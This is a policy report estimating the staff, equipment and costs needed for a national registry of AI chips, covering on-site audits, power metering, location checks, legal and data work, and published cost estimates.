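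In the simplest test, auditors disconnect the customer's storage, start the server from their own drive, and run a calculation whose answer and normal running time they know. The calculation won't run on a dummy and takes too long on an older chip. At least one person on each team needs the system administration skills to do this without damaging the machine or exposing the customer's data.

Newer Nvidia chips support a stronger test called attestation. The chip signs measurements of its own state using a key built into it, and an Nvidia service checks the signature. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software runs this check daily or on demand, but only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Auditors would still need the calculation test for H100s, which belong to the older Hopper generation.

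A valid signature shows that a genuine chip responded, but not necessarily the one in front of the auditor. A dummy server could forward the request to a real chip in another country. Auditors can guard against this by unplugging the server from the operator's network and sending the request and receiving the reply through their own laptop. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracts a chip's private key can also defeat remote checks by impersonating the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by a fingerprint of the hardware instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, so auditors can't rely on it yet.

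Chips in storage are the hardest to test. The alleged dummies stood in a rented warehouse, where nobody expects servers to be running. Starting servers there to test them would be difficult, because eight H100s can draw 5.6 kilowatts, more than most wall sockets supply. The team could open some cases and examine the boards, or pick a few servers at random and watch the operator start them at the nearest data center. It should also ask for security footage from the days before the visit. According to the Justice Department, surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker preparing the dummies.

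### Returns and discrepancies

The team then checks the spare chips on the shelves and those the operator reports as failed or returned. This site would report about 310 failures between quarterly visits. If one in ten of these reports were false, tracing 22 of them would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one false report. The auditors should ask the vendor directly whether each chip arrived, because an operator that lies about failures can also forge a receipt.

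On the last afternoon, the auditors go through the discrepancies with the operator and decide which ones need a return visit. They keep photographs, copies of documents and a log of who has handled them, in case the operator contests a penalty.

Someone outside the team then has to review the file and close it. An older audit by the Commerce Department OIG found that some BIS end-use checks stayed open for years because no supervisor had given them a final rating. It also found that staff had entered some data inaccurately or late. If a reviewer spends one day on each visit, the large host needs 120 reviewer days a year, which is more than half a post.

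### From visits to posts

Suppose each visit takes three auditors three days, which is roughly what the steps above add up to. At seven working hours a day, the team has 63 labor hours. A pair of auditors uses 13 of these to count the racks and 29 to do the 29 item checks. That leaves 21 hours for records, spares, the write-up and site security. The large host's average site has a third more racks but only 8 chips to test, so the same team would have time to spare.

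The number of posts depends on how many days a year each auditor can spend in the field. The IAEA's rate is about 52 days. Domestic auditors with short trips might manage 100, which would still leave about half their working time for preparation, reports and training.

| | Small host | Large host |
|---|---|---|
| Routine visits a year | 32 | 120 |
| Field days a year | 288 | 1,080 |
| Auditors at 52 field days each | 6 | 21 |
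| Auditors at 100 field days each | 3 | 11 |

The lower figures are too tight in practice. At 100 field days a year, a team of three can make 33 visits. The small host needs 32, so one long illness would put it behind schedule. Four or five auditors is a more realistic minimum. The large host needs four full teams, or 12 auditors.

Visits outside the routine schedule add to the workload. If two auditors visit one in ten of the small holders for a day each year, that adds 8 field days in the small host and 80 in the large one, where the extra work is nearly enough for another post. Return visits and searches for undeclared sites are harder to predict.

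The registry also needs a verified starting inventory. If a pair of auditors takes two minutes to scan each server, the small host's 25,000 servers would take about 240 field days, nearly as many as its routine visits take in a year. The large host's 250,000 servers would take about 2,400, more than its routine visits take in two years. The large host would probably do better to hire contractors for this than to recruit permanent auditors it won't need later.

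### What power engineers do

Metering gives the registry evidence on days when no auditor is present. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates power monitoring as usable today for coarse detection, because data centers already meter their electricity. The engineers' job is to make sure the registry can trust the operator's meter readings.

Power-metering engineers begin with the site's electrical drawings and trace every route by which power can reach the servers, including backup generators and any on-site power plant. A single unmetered cable could supply a hall that never appears in the readings. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists placing a data center inside a power plant as one way to evade energy monitoring.

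The engineers then decide where to measure power. The utility's meter at the site entrance records the whole site's use, including chillers and office lights. Meters at the output of the battery-backed supplies that feed the server halls record mostly the computers' use, separating it from cooling, but there are many more of these meters to maintain.

Engineers calibrate each meter by comparing it with a more accurate reference instrument and correcting the difference. They then put numbered seals on the meter and on its current transformers, which scale a large current down to a level the meter can read. The transformers need seals because swapping one would change the reading without anyone touching the meter. The engineers return later to check the seals and repeat the calibration.

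People with these skills work in the metering departments of electricity utilities, in calibration laboratories, and in firms that test new data centers before they open. They need a license or training to work near high voltages, and enough knowledge of servers to judge whether a reading makes sense.

### How many chips a meter can miss

Suppose each chip uses about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server and network equipment. The Colossus figure is higher, at 1.5 kilowatts per chip, but it covers the whole site. An average small-host site would then have a chip load of 25 megawatts. A meter there that reads 1 percent low would miss 250 kilowatts, enough to hide about 250 chips.

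Better meters reduce the error. Utilities commonly bill large customers with meters rated to within 0.2 or 0.5 percent, which would hide 50 or 125 chips at this site, although the current transformers add some error. Using several meters also helps because their errors can partly cancel. If 20 meters share the load equally and each has an independent error of about 1 percent, the total is off by about 0.22 percent, or 56 chips. The errors don't cancel if the engineers calibrated all 20 meters against the same faulty reference.

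Measuring only at the site entrance is much less accurate. Suppose cooling and electrical losses take 8 MW on a typical day. If the engineers misjudge that by 10 percent, perhaps because the weather was hotter than they assumed, they are off by 800 kW, the power used by 800 chips.

Small errors at each site also add up across the country. If every site's meters read 1 percent low, the small host could lose 2,000 chips unnoticed and the large host 20,000. Each loss would be twice what the inspection program aims to catch. Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse energy measurements may detect only large violations. Metering is much better at showing a sudden change at one site. Removing 5,000 chips from this site, for example, would cut its chip load by a fifth.

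Comparing the declared chips with the metered load works best when all the chips are busy. Suppose a busy chip and its share of the server draw 1 kilowatt, and an idle one draws 0.3 kilowatts. If 5,000 of the site's 25,000 chips are idle, the site draws 21.5 megawatts, the same as if 21,500 chips were busy and 3,500 were missing. The engineers could ask the operator to run every chip at full power for an hour, but this would interrupt paying customers and, at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, cost the operator up to $50,000 in lost income. A cheaper option is to compare the declared chips with the month's highest load, which sets a lower limit on how many chips were running.

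Mixed chip generations cause a similar problem. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts and Nvidia's newer B200 about 1,000. An operator could replace 700 B200s with 1,000 H100s without changing the maximum load, even though the B200s have much more total computing power. The engineers can reduce the ambiguity by metering each hall separately and asking operators to keep only one chip generation in each hall.

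An operator can also cheat by running electric heaters in place of missing chips. Ansari notes that H100s already have counters that track power consumption. An engineer may be able to detect the heaters by adding up the counter readings and checking whether the meter shows more power than they account for. But the chip designers built these counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against a determined cheat. An operator able to falsify the readings could make their total match the meter.

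A registry doesn't need its engineers to work out what the chips are doing, which would be a much harder job. According to Ansari, classifiers have recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy using power and other data from cooperative data centers, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart expect classifying workloads from power consumption to be difficult when a state is trying to cheat.

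### Engineers and the price of meters

Staffing depends mainly on how often engineers visit. This planning estimate assumes that two engineers spend two weeks setting up each site and return for three days a year to recalibrate the meters and check the seals, and that reviewing the site's data takes a total of half a day a month. Setup then takes 20 engineer-days per site, and routine work takes 12 a year. A pilot at one or two sites would quickly improve these assumptions.

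The small host would need 160 engineer-days for setup and then 96 a year, about half of one person's time at 200 working days a year. It should still have two engineers, since one working alone could break a seal and replace it unseen. They could spend the rest of their time on location checks or hardware testing, or the registry could hire them part-time from a utility. The large host would need 1,200 engineer-days for setup and then 720 a year, or about four full-time engineers. If it spread the setup over two years, it would need three extra engineers for those years.

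Metering costs vary with the voltage, the condition of the existing meters and whether the operator must shut off part of the supply during installation. As a placeholder until suppliers give quotes, suppose each new metering point costs $10,000 installed and covers 1.25 MW of chip load. An average small-host site would need 20 points, which would cost $200,000. The small host would pay $1.6 million for all its sites and the large host about $16 million.

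Even if the real price of the meters were several times higher, it would be small compared with the price of the hardware. At the $40,000 per chip that CNAS used, the chips at one small-host site are worth $1 billion. Many operators already have suitable meters, which the registry would only have to pay to test and seal. The government could require operators to pay for new meters as a condition of registration, but its own engineers should calibrate them and hold the seals.

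### Remote checks as a substitute for labor

In a video walkthrough, an auditor in an office directs a technician who carries a camera through the site. Avellar considers this less labor-intensive than a visit but easier to fake, for example with AI-generated video. If two auditors each spend a day on a walkthrough, it takes 2 working days, compared with 9 for a visit. Replacing half the routine visits would cut the small host's total from 288 days to 176 and the large host's from 1,080 to 660. At 100 field days per auditor, that saves about one post in the small host and four in the large one.

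Inspecting by video would rule out tests that require handling the hardware, and the registry would probably also miss some of what auditors find by looking around. In other industries, auditors of companies' management systems record fewer violations when they work remotely, possibly because they have more trouble getting documents. The difference is smaller for teams with more on-site experience, so the registry should use experienced field auditors for video inspections. These auditors can make it harder for a site to stage what they see by making unpredictable requests, such as asking the technician to unplug a particular server and checking that it disappears from the site's management software.

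Delay-based location checks, which time signals between a chip and servers at known places, called landmarks, need even less labor per chip. If a message travels from a landmark to the chip and back in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometers from that landmark. Measurements from several landmarks narrow down the area. An unsigned implementation plan, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests that each landmark take about 20 measurements and use the fastest, to reduce the effect of network congestion. An operator can add delay but can't easily remove it, so routing messages through another country only makes the estimate less precise.

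Research cited in the plan achieved accuracy within 100 kilometers using 80 landmarks in Europe and similar precision using 450 in the United States. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, worldwide coverage may need fewer than 500. A single host would need landmarks only in and around its own territory and could rent them from cloud providers.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. At the $300,000 per post that CNAS used, two engineers alone would cost more than that within two years. Staff would also have to handle 200 false alarms a day if the large host tested all its chips daily and one test in 10,000 wrongly placed a chip abroad. Under the implementation plan, the system would therefore flag a chip only after repeated suspicious readings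 over hours or days. Staff might then need to ask internet providers how they route the traffic before opening an investigation. Two network engineers is a reasonable starting assumption for either host, because software does the measuring and the number of landmarks depends more on geography than on the number of chips.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would save the registry the work of building its own system, but it covers only a fraction of the world's chips. Voltgrid News reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will keep inspecting customers' sites in person, which suggests the company doesn't regard the software as a full replacement for inspections.

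Georgetown's CSET found location checks more cost-effective than physical inspections for enforcing US export controls, and concluded that the best approach would probably combine location checks with a small number of inspections. Location checks are less useful to a host country, whose inspectors travel shorter distances. The host also needs to know which building a chip is in, and CSET put the checks' accuracy at about 20 miles at best.

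Remote checks could let the large host visit each site once a year instead of twice. It would need 6 auditors instead of 12, plus two network engineers, saving four posts overall. Testing about 15 chips per visit would keep the number of chip checks the same, and with it the chance of detecting a loss spread evenly over all the sites. But auditors would reach only half the sites in any six months, so if 10,000 chips left a single site, they would have only about an even chance of visiting it in that period. The registry would rely on remote evidence to detect losses at the sites they hadn't visited. The site's metered chip load would fall by about 10 MW unless the operator ran heaters, and the missing chips would either respond from somewhere else or stop responding. Since an operator can blame a lack of response on maintenance, the registry should send auditors whenever a large group of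 chips stops responding for more than a few days, and should keep enough auditors free to do so.

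## Legal, data and security staff

Auditors can't check a data center until lawyers have secured their right to enter it and data staff have given them an accurate list of the chips inside. Security staff must protect that list from thieves and foreign spies. The table gives planning estimates for these office posts once the registry is running. The low figures assume an auditing registry that borrows some services from a parent ministry, while the high figures assume a treaty-grade registry that runs its own.

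| Posts | Small host | Large host |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 2–3 | 4–7 |
| Filing and mismatches | 2–3 | 7–10 |
| Analysis of outside data | 1–2 | 2–4 |
| IT system | 1–2 | 2–3 |
| Security | 2–4 | 4–10 |
| Total | 8–14 | 19–34 |

The most useful comparison is with the UK's accounts of nuclear material. Euratom, the European nuclear body, kept these until the UK left it. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) then took over with new regulations, new staff and a new IT system, and the new regime began operating at the end of 2020.

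### Lawyers before and after launch

The lawyers first have to establish what the government can do without a new law. Convergence Analysis concluded that the US executive branch could create a chip registry under its existing powers, but that only Congress could provide extra money for it. Other governments may need a new law both to create a registry and to fund it.

The reporting rules have to define a chip, a holder and a deadline. A rule that lists chip models by name goes out of date when the next model launches, and a rule that binds only owners does not cover operators who lease chips.

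Rights of entry are harder to draft because several companies may control the same rack. A landlord may own the building, while a cloud provider runs the servers and a customer holds the key to the cage. The law has to bind all of them, let auditors interrupt a job and open a server, and settle who pays if an auditor breaks the server. Entering an unregistered building will usually take a court warrant, so lawyers should work out in advance whether an unexplained 5 MW load would be enough to get one. They should also check that the powers cover the whole country, including any free zones with their own courts. ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* mentions such a gap, as the regulator has no legal power to give safeguards assurances for British territories in Latin America.

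Operators will want protection for their trade secrets, since a competitor can work out a company's capacity from its chip count. Lawyers have to write confidentiality rules and decide how the registry answers freedom-of-information requests. In a treaty-grade registry, they also have to agree with foreign inspectors on what the inspectors can see at each site. Staff might cover customers' names on the racks, for example, but leave the serial numbers readable.

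The host can't order a foreign supplier, such as a company in California, to hand over its sales records. It can refuse to admit chips that the seller hasn't reported, or negotiate an agreement. There are only a few vendors to negotiate with, but a small host has little leverage over any of them and might do better to bargain jointly with its neighbors.

Legal work on drafting, entry powers and supplier agreements peaks in the year or two before launch. The amount of work barely depends on the number of chips, so either host might need three extra lawyers for 18 months, perhaps on loan from the justice ministry. Some drafting continues after launch. For example, the UK government reviewed its nuclear accounting regulations in 2023 and consulted on changes in 2025, and ONR hoped the new version would take effect in 2026.

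Penalties and appeals begin after launch and grow with the number of holders. Suppose one registered site in 50 contests a penalty each year, and each case takes 60 lawyer-days. The small host, with 48 sites including small clusters, would have about one case a year. The large host, with 460, would have about nine, enough for nearly three lawyers. Each host needs roughly one more post for advice, rule changes and suppliers, and the small host needs a second lawyer for cover. If access arrangements for foreign inspectors take ten lawyer-days a year at each main site, they add less than half a post in the small host and three posts in the large one.

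Court cases may also need their own funding. According to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020/21* (2021), the regulator can charge operators for investigations and for legal advice before a prosecution, but not for the prosecution itself, which a ring-fenced government grant covers. If a court awards costs, the money repays the grant and any surplus goes to the Treasury, so the regulator can't profit from prosecuting. A registry funded by fees would need a similar grant, or it might avoid prosecutions it couldn't afford.

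Charging for monitoring might also make new holders less willing to come forward, as the UK business department (BEIS) warned in *The Draft Nuclear Safeguards Fees Regulations 20XX* (2020). A chip registry depends on university labs and small firms to declare themselves, so this is a reason to exempt them from fees.

Lawyers may also have to run a reward scheme for tips, which would involve judging claims and protecting informants' names. Grunewald and Fist recommend such a scheme for chip smuggling, modeled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that has awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2011.

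### Matching the records

Data staff receive several descriptions of the same shipment. The seller lists serial numbers; customs records boxes, weights and declared values; and the operator reports what it installed. Customs data is the least reliable for finding chips by description, because smugglers lie on the forms. Grunewald and Fist reviewed interviews with Chinese chip sellers, most of whom said they used simple tricks such as relabeling shipments as tea or toys.

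Software can do most of the routine checking. ONR's *Annex A*, the list of requirements for the UK's nuclear accounting system, included checks that each return was complete and consistent with other records. One check would catch plutonium arriving in an area allowed to hold only uranium, and another would catch material that left one area but never reached the next. A chip registry would look for a serial number registered at two sites, or a chip sold after its owner had reported it destroyed.

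The large host's workload would resemble that of the UK's ONR. In 2025 ONR handled more than a thousand reports, with about 500,000 lines of data, from 67 main accounting areas. It also regulated more than 130 small holders, many on a reduced reporting scheme. If the large host's stock grew by 20 percent a year and another 5 percent of its chips failed and needed replacing, its 60 main sites and 400 small clusters would report about 500,000 arrivals and 100,000 failures a year.

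Staff spend their time on the cases that software can't clear. The next table assumes that chips arrive in consignments of 500, so the small host receives 100 consignments a year and the large one receives 1,000.

| Staff days a year | Small host | Large host |
|---|---|---|
| Queries on returns (1 return in 10, half a day each) | 29 | 276 |
| Consignments that don't match (1 in 5, three days each) | 60 | 600 |
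| Full investigations (1 mismatch in 10, another 20 days each) | 40 | 400 |
| Total | 129 | 1,276 |

At 200 working days per post, this work fills less than one post in the small host and more than six in the large one. The small host still needs two people, so one can approve the other's decisions. A host whose stock doubled in a year would have about four times as many arrivals, and would have to automate more of this work or hire more people than the high figures show.

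Staffing at two nuclear accounting offices suggests that the large host's total of 11–17 data, analysis and IT posts is about right. BEIS expected the UK's accounting work to cost £4.4 million in 2022/23, about 40 percent of the whole regime's cost. Forty percent of the regime's 7,242 staff days a year is roughly 15 posts.

The US system also had about 15 staff and took filings from up to 1,000 submitters, according to Axis 12 and NAC International's *Annex D*, the winning bid for the UK software. Before NAC rebuilt it in the early 1990s, the system needed about 40 people, most of them programmers, and afterwards it needed only two programmers. This is a bidder's account of its own success, but it suggests that a registry with good software should hire mainly people who understand the records.

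### A gap of 200 chips

Suppose a seller reports shipping 5,000 chips to an operator, and the operator registers 4,800. That leaves 200 chips unaccounted for, enough to fill 25 eight-chip servers. At $40,000 each, those chips are worth $8 million.

The software first compares serial numbers, because totals can mislead. If ten of the operator's 4,800 numbers aren't on the seller's list, then 210 chips are missing and another ten have no known origin. If all 4,800 match, an investigator gets a list of the 200 missing serial numbers and looks at how they are grouped. If they all belong to one late pallet, the servers may still be in transit or at a firm that assembles racks, and the investigator may just need to wait a week.

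The investigator then asks customs how many servers crossed the border. If customs cleared 625, the gap arose inside the country. If it cleared 600, the other 25 may never have arrived, and the freight company has to explain where they went. A form that gives only the weight can still help, since 25 servers of this type weigh about three tonnes.

Next, the operator gets a few days to reply. It may have put the servers in a storeroom and forgotten to register them, sent them to a sister company's site, or returned them as faulty. The investigator can check each explanation with someone else, using evidence such as a delivery note or the vendor's returns record. The vendor can also say whether anyone has requested support for the missing serial numbers, and from where.

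If no explanation holds up, an analyst checks whether the same freight company or reseller is linked to other gaps, and auditors visit the site. Before the investigator can close the case, a second person should read the evidence and approve the decision. The 200 chips should stay recorded as missing until then.

Random item checks could not have found these chips, because nobody had registered them. But matching relies on the seller's honesty, and the defendants in the Super Micro case include a co-founder of the company that made the servers. A registry should therefore collect sales records from the chip designer as well as the server maker.

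### What the IT system costs

The cost figures for the UK's nuclear accounting system are incomplete. A minister put the cost of setting up the whole regime, including the software, at £10 million in an answer republished by Parallel Parliament. Contracts Finder (2021), the government's procurement site, lists a later contract for hosting, support and further development at £737,614 for two years, or about half a million dollars a year.

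In their bid, Axis 12 and NAC International give the US system's development budget as $4–5 million, but elsewhere they say it cost more than $5 million and took over five years. That is roughly $10 million in today's money. NAC later spent more than six person-years on a standard product that it could adapt for each country, which is about $2 million of labor at $300,000 per post per year.

A reasonable planning range is $3–10 million to build a registry system and $0.5–1.5 million a year to run it. The low end assumes the host adapts an existing product, and the high end assumes it builds a new one to strict security rules. Both hosts would pay about the same because the system would handle very little data. ONR's *Statement of Service Requirement* gives an expected volume of about one gigabyte a year for the entire UK nuclear industry. Spread across each host's chips, the cost of building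 the system would be $15–50 per chip for the small host and $1.50–5 for the large one.

The timetable is a bigger risk than the price. ONR invited bids in March 2018 and called its end-of-December deadline "absolute and non-negotiable". The contract allowed about half a year for development and testing after an initial study (ONR, 2018). The handover from Euratom then slipped to the end of 2020, and ONR was still developing and testing its accounting system that year. The government paid ONR £15.5 million for the regime, including £9 million for staff, in the two years to March 2021, and only the last three months of that period came after launch.

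A registry should plan for at least two years, including several months of running the old and new records side by side. The US nuclear system ran both for a full year.

Choosing the reporting format early can save work later. UK operators report in one format and the IAEA receives another, and ONR is still helping the agency understand why the translated reports differ from site records. A host that may join a treaty should collect data in a form it can hand over unchanged.

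### Why better analysis needs more inspectors

Matching reports works only for companies that file them. Finding the others takes analysts who can connect company registers, shipping records, property deeds and power data. These analysts also need good tools, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lacked in 2022. *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, a study published that year by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and based on more than 50 interviews, reported that BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Excel. Their main trade database was so unreliable that the same search, run twice, could return different records. One interviewee said that enforcement officers spent 80 percent of their time looking for data and 20 percent analyzing it.

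CSIS recommended spending $25 million a year for five years on data sets, a platform to combine them, specialist analysts and training. The platform might, for example, flag a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe that shares a phone number with a supplier of engines to the Russian military, and a person would then investigate the match.

CSIS also asked for $18.4 million a year and 48 posts for enforcement, plus $1.2 million for secure office space. It reasoned that more productive analysts would identify more suspicious companies for agents to inspect or investigate. BIS's analysts were already producing more leads than its agents could follow up. With the request for analysis, the total is $44.6 million a year, with about 74 cents going to enforcement staff for every dollar spent on analysis.

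These figures deserve some caution. CSIS based the $25 million on what experts said comparable government systems cost and published no itemized budget. One of the study's two funders was Accrete AI, which sells AI analysis software. CSIS also claimed that better technology could make analysts five to ten times as productive. Reversing the 80/20 split would give them only four times as many hours for analysis, so the rest of the gain would have to come from faster analysis, which nobody had measured.

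Neither host needs a $25 million program, because a registry follows one product from a few vendors into one country, while BIS has to watch thousands of kinds of goods across the world and search hundreds of billions of records. The link between analysts and inspectors is more relevant to a registry. If each analyst produces one lead a month that justifies a full site visit, and each visit takes nine field days, each analyst adds 108 field days a year, slightly more than one auditor's capacity. A registry that hires an analyst should therefore plan to hire another auditor to keep up with the leads.

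### Protecting the database

The registry holds every operator's chip locations in one national list. A thief could use it to pick a poorly guarded warehouse, and a hostile state could use it to choose targets for sabotage. An operator that saw the inspection schedule could put missing chips back before inspectors arrived. The rules that flag suspicious companies also need protection. Officials asked CSIS not to publish details of BIS's data sources, because smugglers had changed their behavior after earlier disclosures.

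Everyone who can see the national list should have a security clearance, including the software supplier's staff. ONR required clearance for everyone working on its system and insisted that the data stay in the UK. Such requirements narrow the choice of suppliers. NAC's American developers had no UK clearance, so in ONR's *Clarification questions and answers* (2018) the bidders proposed that Axis 12, a British company, provide cleared staff. They also warned that customers usually add security requirements once they understand the product, so the budget should include a reserve. Secure rooms cost less than the staff who work in them, at $25,000 a year for each new enforcement post based on the CSIS figure.

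Security clearance can't rule out bribery, so no single employee should be able to hide a diversion. If a bribed clerk tries to mark 500 stolen chips as destroyed, the system should block the change until a second person has seen the vendor's confirmation. The people who select the inspection samples shouldn't be able to edit entries, and the administrators who maintain the software shouldn't be able to approve them. A security officer should review the activity logs, which administrators must not be able to alter.

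ONR's requirements include several of these controls. Users can never edit what an operator submitted, the system keeps the original and logs every change, and a person must approve each report before it goes to the IAEA. Buyers should test such features themselves. Outside testers rated the security of NAC's product above that of two competitors but found no record of what users had done. Axis 12 and NAC International replied that the testers had received a version without the logs.

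The small host will struggle to keep all these duties separate with only four to seven data, analysis and IT staff. It could ask the national audit office to approve large write-offs and another ministry to hold the logs. Its own security staff would be a manager and an engineer at the low end, plus a vetting officer and a second engineer at the high end.

The large host needs those four posts from the start. Its high figure includes six more people to watch the system around the clock, since a year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,400. Most governments already have a cybersecurity center with a night shift, and paying it to watch the registry would be cheaper than hiring those six people.

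## Published cost estimates and what they leave out

Published estimates for tracking AI chips run from about $2 million to $12 million a year, but none covers the cost of a national registry. The lowest covers US officials who would write rules and process license applications. The highest covers staff in 30 offices around the world, who would examine chips that arrive by mail. A host state can still use the inputs to these estimates if it removes the posts it doesn't need and adds the work the estimates leave out.

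### Chips by mail

CNAS published the most detailed cost estimate in October 2023. It put the stock of exported controlled chips at about 1 million. BIS would select chips to check, and their owners would mail them to the nearest office of the US Commercial Service, the Commerce Department's network of trade offices abroad. The costs below are for 500 checks a year.

| Item | Calculation | Cost a year |
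|---|---|---|
| Staff | 33 posts at $300,000 | $9.9 million |
| Cameras and scanners | 2 sets at each of 30 offices, $10,000 a set, replaced every five years | $0.12 million |
| Swap-out chips for owners | 100 chips at $40,000, spread over five years | $0.8 million |
| Checks | 500 at $200 | $0.1 million |
| Total | | $10.92 million |

For 5,000 checks, CNAS changes only the cost of the checks themselves. It rises to $1 million, which brings the total to $11.82 million.

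Staff make up about 90 percent of the first total, so the estimate depends mainly on the number of posts and the cost of each. CNAS calculated an average BIS salary of $141,000 for 2022, doubled it to cover office space, equipment and other overheads, and rounded up to $300,000. It then checked its total against BIS's newest program, which reviews foreign information technology for security risks. That program's expected spending was $37.6 million a year for 114 new posts, or about $330,000 each. At that rate, 33 posts would cost $10.9 million, almost exactly the CNAS total. The comparison supports the estimated cost per post but not the number of posts, because CNAS used 33 in both calculations.

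Newer figures from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for US lawmakers, fall on either side of $300,000. CBO's *H.R. 7003, BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails* (2026) puts salary, benefits and operating expenses at about $390,000 a year for each technical expert BIS would hire at senior pay rates. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) allows $240,000 for each ordinary staff member, but this seems to cover only compensation. For a US agency, $300,000 is still a reasonable average across a mixed team, though probably too low for chip-security specialists.

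The number of posts in the CNAS estimate reflects geography more than workload, because it provides for someone within reach of the chips wherever they are. If 30 offices share 500 checks, each office handles about 17 a year. At ten minutes per chip, that gives a full-time employee under three hours of inspection work a year.

A host state needs only one office. The CNAS inputs give a total of about $1.5 million for three central staff, one inspector, two sets of equipment, 18 swap-out chips and 920 checks a year. That would cover the item checks planned for either host, if mailing in chips were good enough.

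CNAS's estimate of $200 per check is probably too low. CNAS lists $50 to ship the chip, $50 to ship a replacement and $50 for staff time. The remaining $50 may be for return postage. The estimate doesn't seem to include insurance, which at a premium of 0.5 percent would add $200 each time a $40,000 chip is shipped. Even so, tripling the cost per check would add only $200,000 to the total for 500 checks.

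Errors in the cost per check matter more as the program grows. CNAS described its $10–12 million program as able to inspect 30,000 chips a year, but the program would stay within that budget only if most of this capacity went unused. At full capacity, the checks would cost $6 million. The swap-out stock, which CNAS sized for 5,000 checks, would have to grow sixfold and cost $4.8 million a year. The program's total cost would be about $21 million.

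CNAS also suggested a pilot for less than $1 million. It would be much cheaper because BIS would set up the registry and then use its existing inspectors instead of hiring 33 people. Even if the pilot's budget doesn't include the inspectors' time, each chip they examine leaves them less time to check other goods. BIS would also have to improve its record-keeping first, because in 2026 the Commerce Department OIG found that BIS's data on end-use checks were incomplete and that some documents were at risk of being lost.

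The pilot's cost estimate for the registry itself also looks too low. UK and US experience with nuclear accounting systems suggested $3–10 million for the software. For less than $1 million, BIS could probably build a simple database for a few cooperative exporters, but not a secure national system.

By June 2025 Grunewald and Fist, who produced the CNAS estimate, had changed their emphasis. Their six recommendations that year included software that checks a chip's location and a duty to notify BIS of chip transfers, but not a mail-in program.

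### A program without inspectors

The Chip Security Act estimate is closer to the cost of an office that handles filings. CBO expects the bill to require ten full-time staff to finalize regulations, process license applications, identify unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. Their compensation would cost about $2.4 million a year, and CBO estimates the total for 2026–2031 at $12 million.

The estimate has no separate item for inspectors, and exporters would have to build any audits or location tracking into their own supply chains. The ten staff would also join an agency that already has lawyers, managers and a licensing system. A new authority would have to pay for all of these, so a host state should treat $2.4 million as the cost of adding a registry to an existing agency.

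### Private auditors

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2026 proposal, by Grunewald and Onni Aarne, would have private companies do the inspections. A company would apply to BIS for accreditation and submit a plan for detecting diversion. BIS would require importers of certain goods to hire an accredited auditor, either as a condition of an export license or in return for a license exemption. The auditor would carry out its plan and report any evidence of a violation. BIS could penalize an auditor that failed to do what it had promised. According to Avellar, no such accreditation system existed as of July 2026.

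Part of the appeal is that inspection capacity grows with the market. If imports double, the fees importers pay auditors also double, and BIS doesn't have to ask Congress for more inspectors. Auditors could also choose their own methods, so they would have a reason to look for cheaper ones.

Grunewald and Aarne estimate that audits would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about 0.005 percent of the purchase price. The two figures imply a price of $50,000 per chip. Grunewald and Aarne call the estimate an upper bound because auditors would compete to cut costs.

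The government would still need its own staff. Grunewald and Aarne estimate, with high uncertainty, that three full-time equivalents (FTE) could start the program in two to five months, and that 6 to 14 FTE could run it. At $300,000 per post, starting the program would cost $150,000 to $375,000, and running it would cost $1.8 million to $4.2 million a year. With 1 million chips, these staff might cost more than the audits. With 10 million, they would be a small part of the total cost, if the same team could still handle the work.

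Private auditors would save the small host little, because it needs only four or five auditors of its own. A single country would need fewer overseers than the IAPS team, which would oversee auditors around the world, but even three would cancel most of the saving. The large host could save more, since it would otherwise employ 12 auditors.

### When the inspected company pays

The proposal's main weakness is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports a diversion may lose the client, and an importer with something to hide will look for a lenient firm.

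Some evidence suggests that reputation limits this problem. *Reputation effects in the market of certifiers* used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal as a natural experiment. Auditors with worse signs of quality lost business, even though the companies they audited paid them.

The effect may be weaker for chip audits. Companies want a respected financial auditor partly because investors and lenders rely on its opinion, whereas a chip importer may need only the approval of any accredited firm. An auditor's reputation also suffers only if its failures come to light, and a missed diversion could stay secret for years.

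Super Micro's financial audits are a mixed example. Ernst & Young resigned in the middle of an audit in October 2024 because it could no longer rely on what management told it (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). Ernst & Young gave up a large client, and Super Micro could not file its annual report on time. But Super Micro announced a replacement auditor within weeks, and a special committee of its board later found no evidence of fraud and concluded that the facts did not support the resignation. The dispute was about the company's accounts, not the location of its chips.

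A registry could reduce the auditor's conflict of interest by choosing the auditor itself and paying it from fees collected from importers. An auditor that resigned would have to tell the registry why before another could take its place. Rules that make clients change auditors every few years, or stop auditors from selling them other services, are weaker remedies because the client still pays the auditor.

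The registry should also repeat some visits with its own staff. If the large host repeated one in ten, it would make 12 repeat visits a year. At nine field days each, these would be slightly more than one auditor's work.

### Cost per check and per visit

Dividing each annual total by the amount of inspection it buys makes the estimates easier to compare. The IAPS rate of 70 inspections a month comes to 840 a year.

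| Program | Cost a year | Checks or visits a year | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 500 mailed-in chips | $10.92 million | 500 checks | $21,800 |
| CNAS, 5,000 mailed-in chips | $11.82 million | 5,000 checks | $2,400 |
| CNAS inputs, one national office | $1.5 million | 920 checks | $1,700 |
| IAPS, auditors only | $2.5 million | 840 visits | $3,000 |
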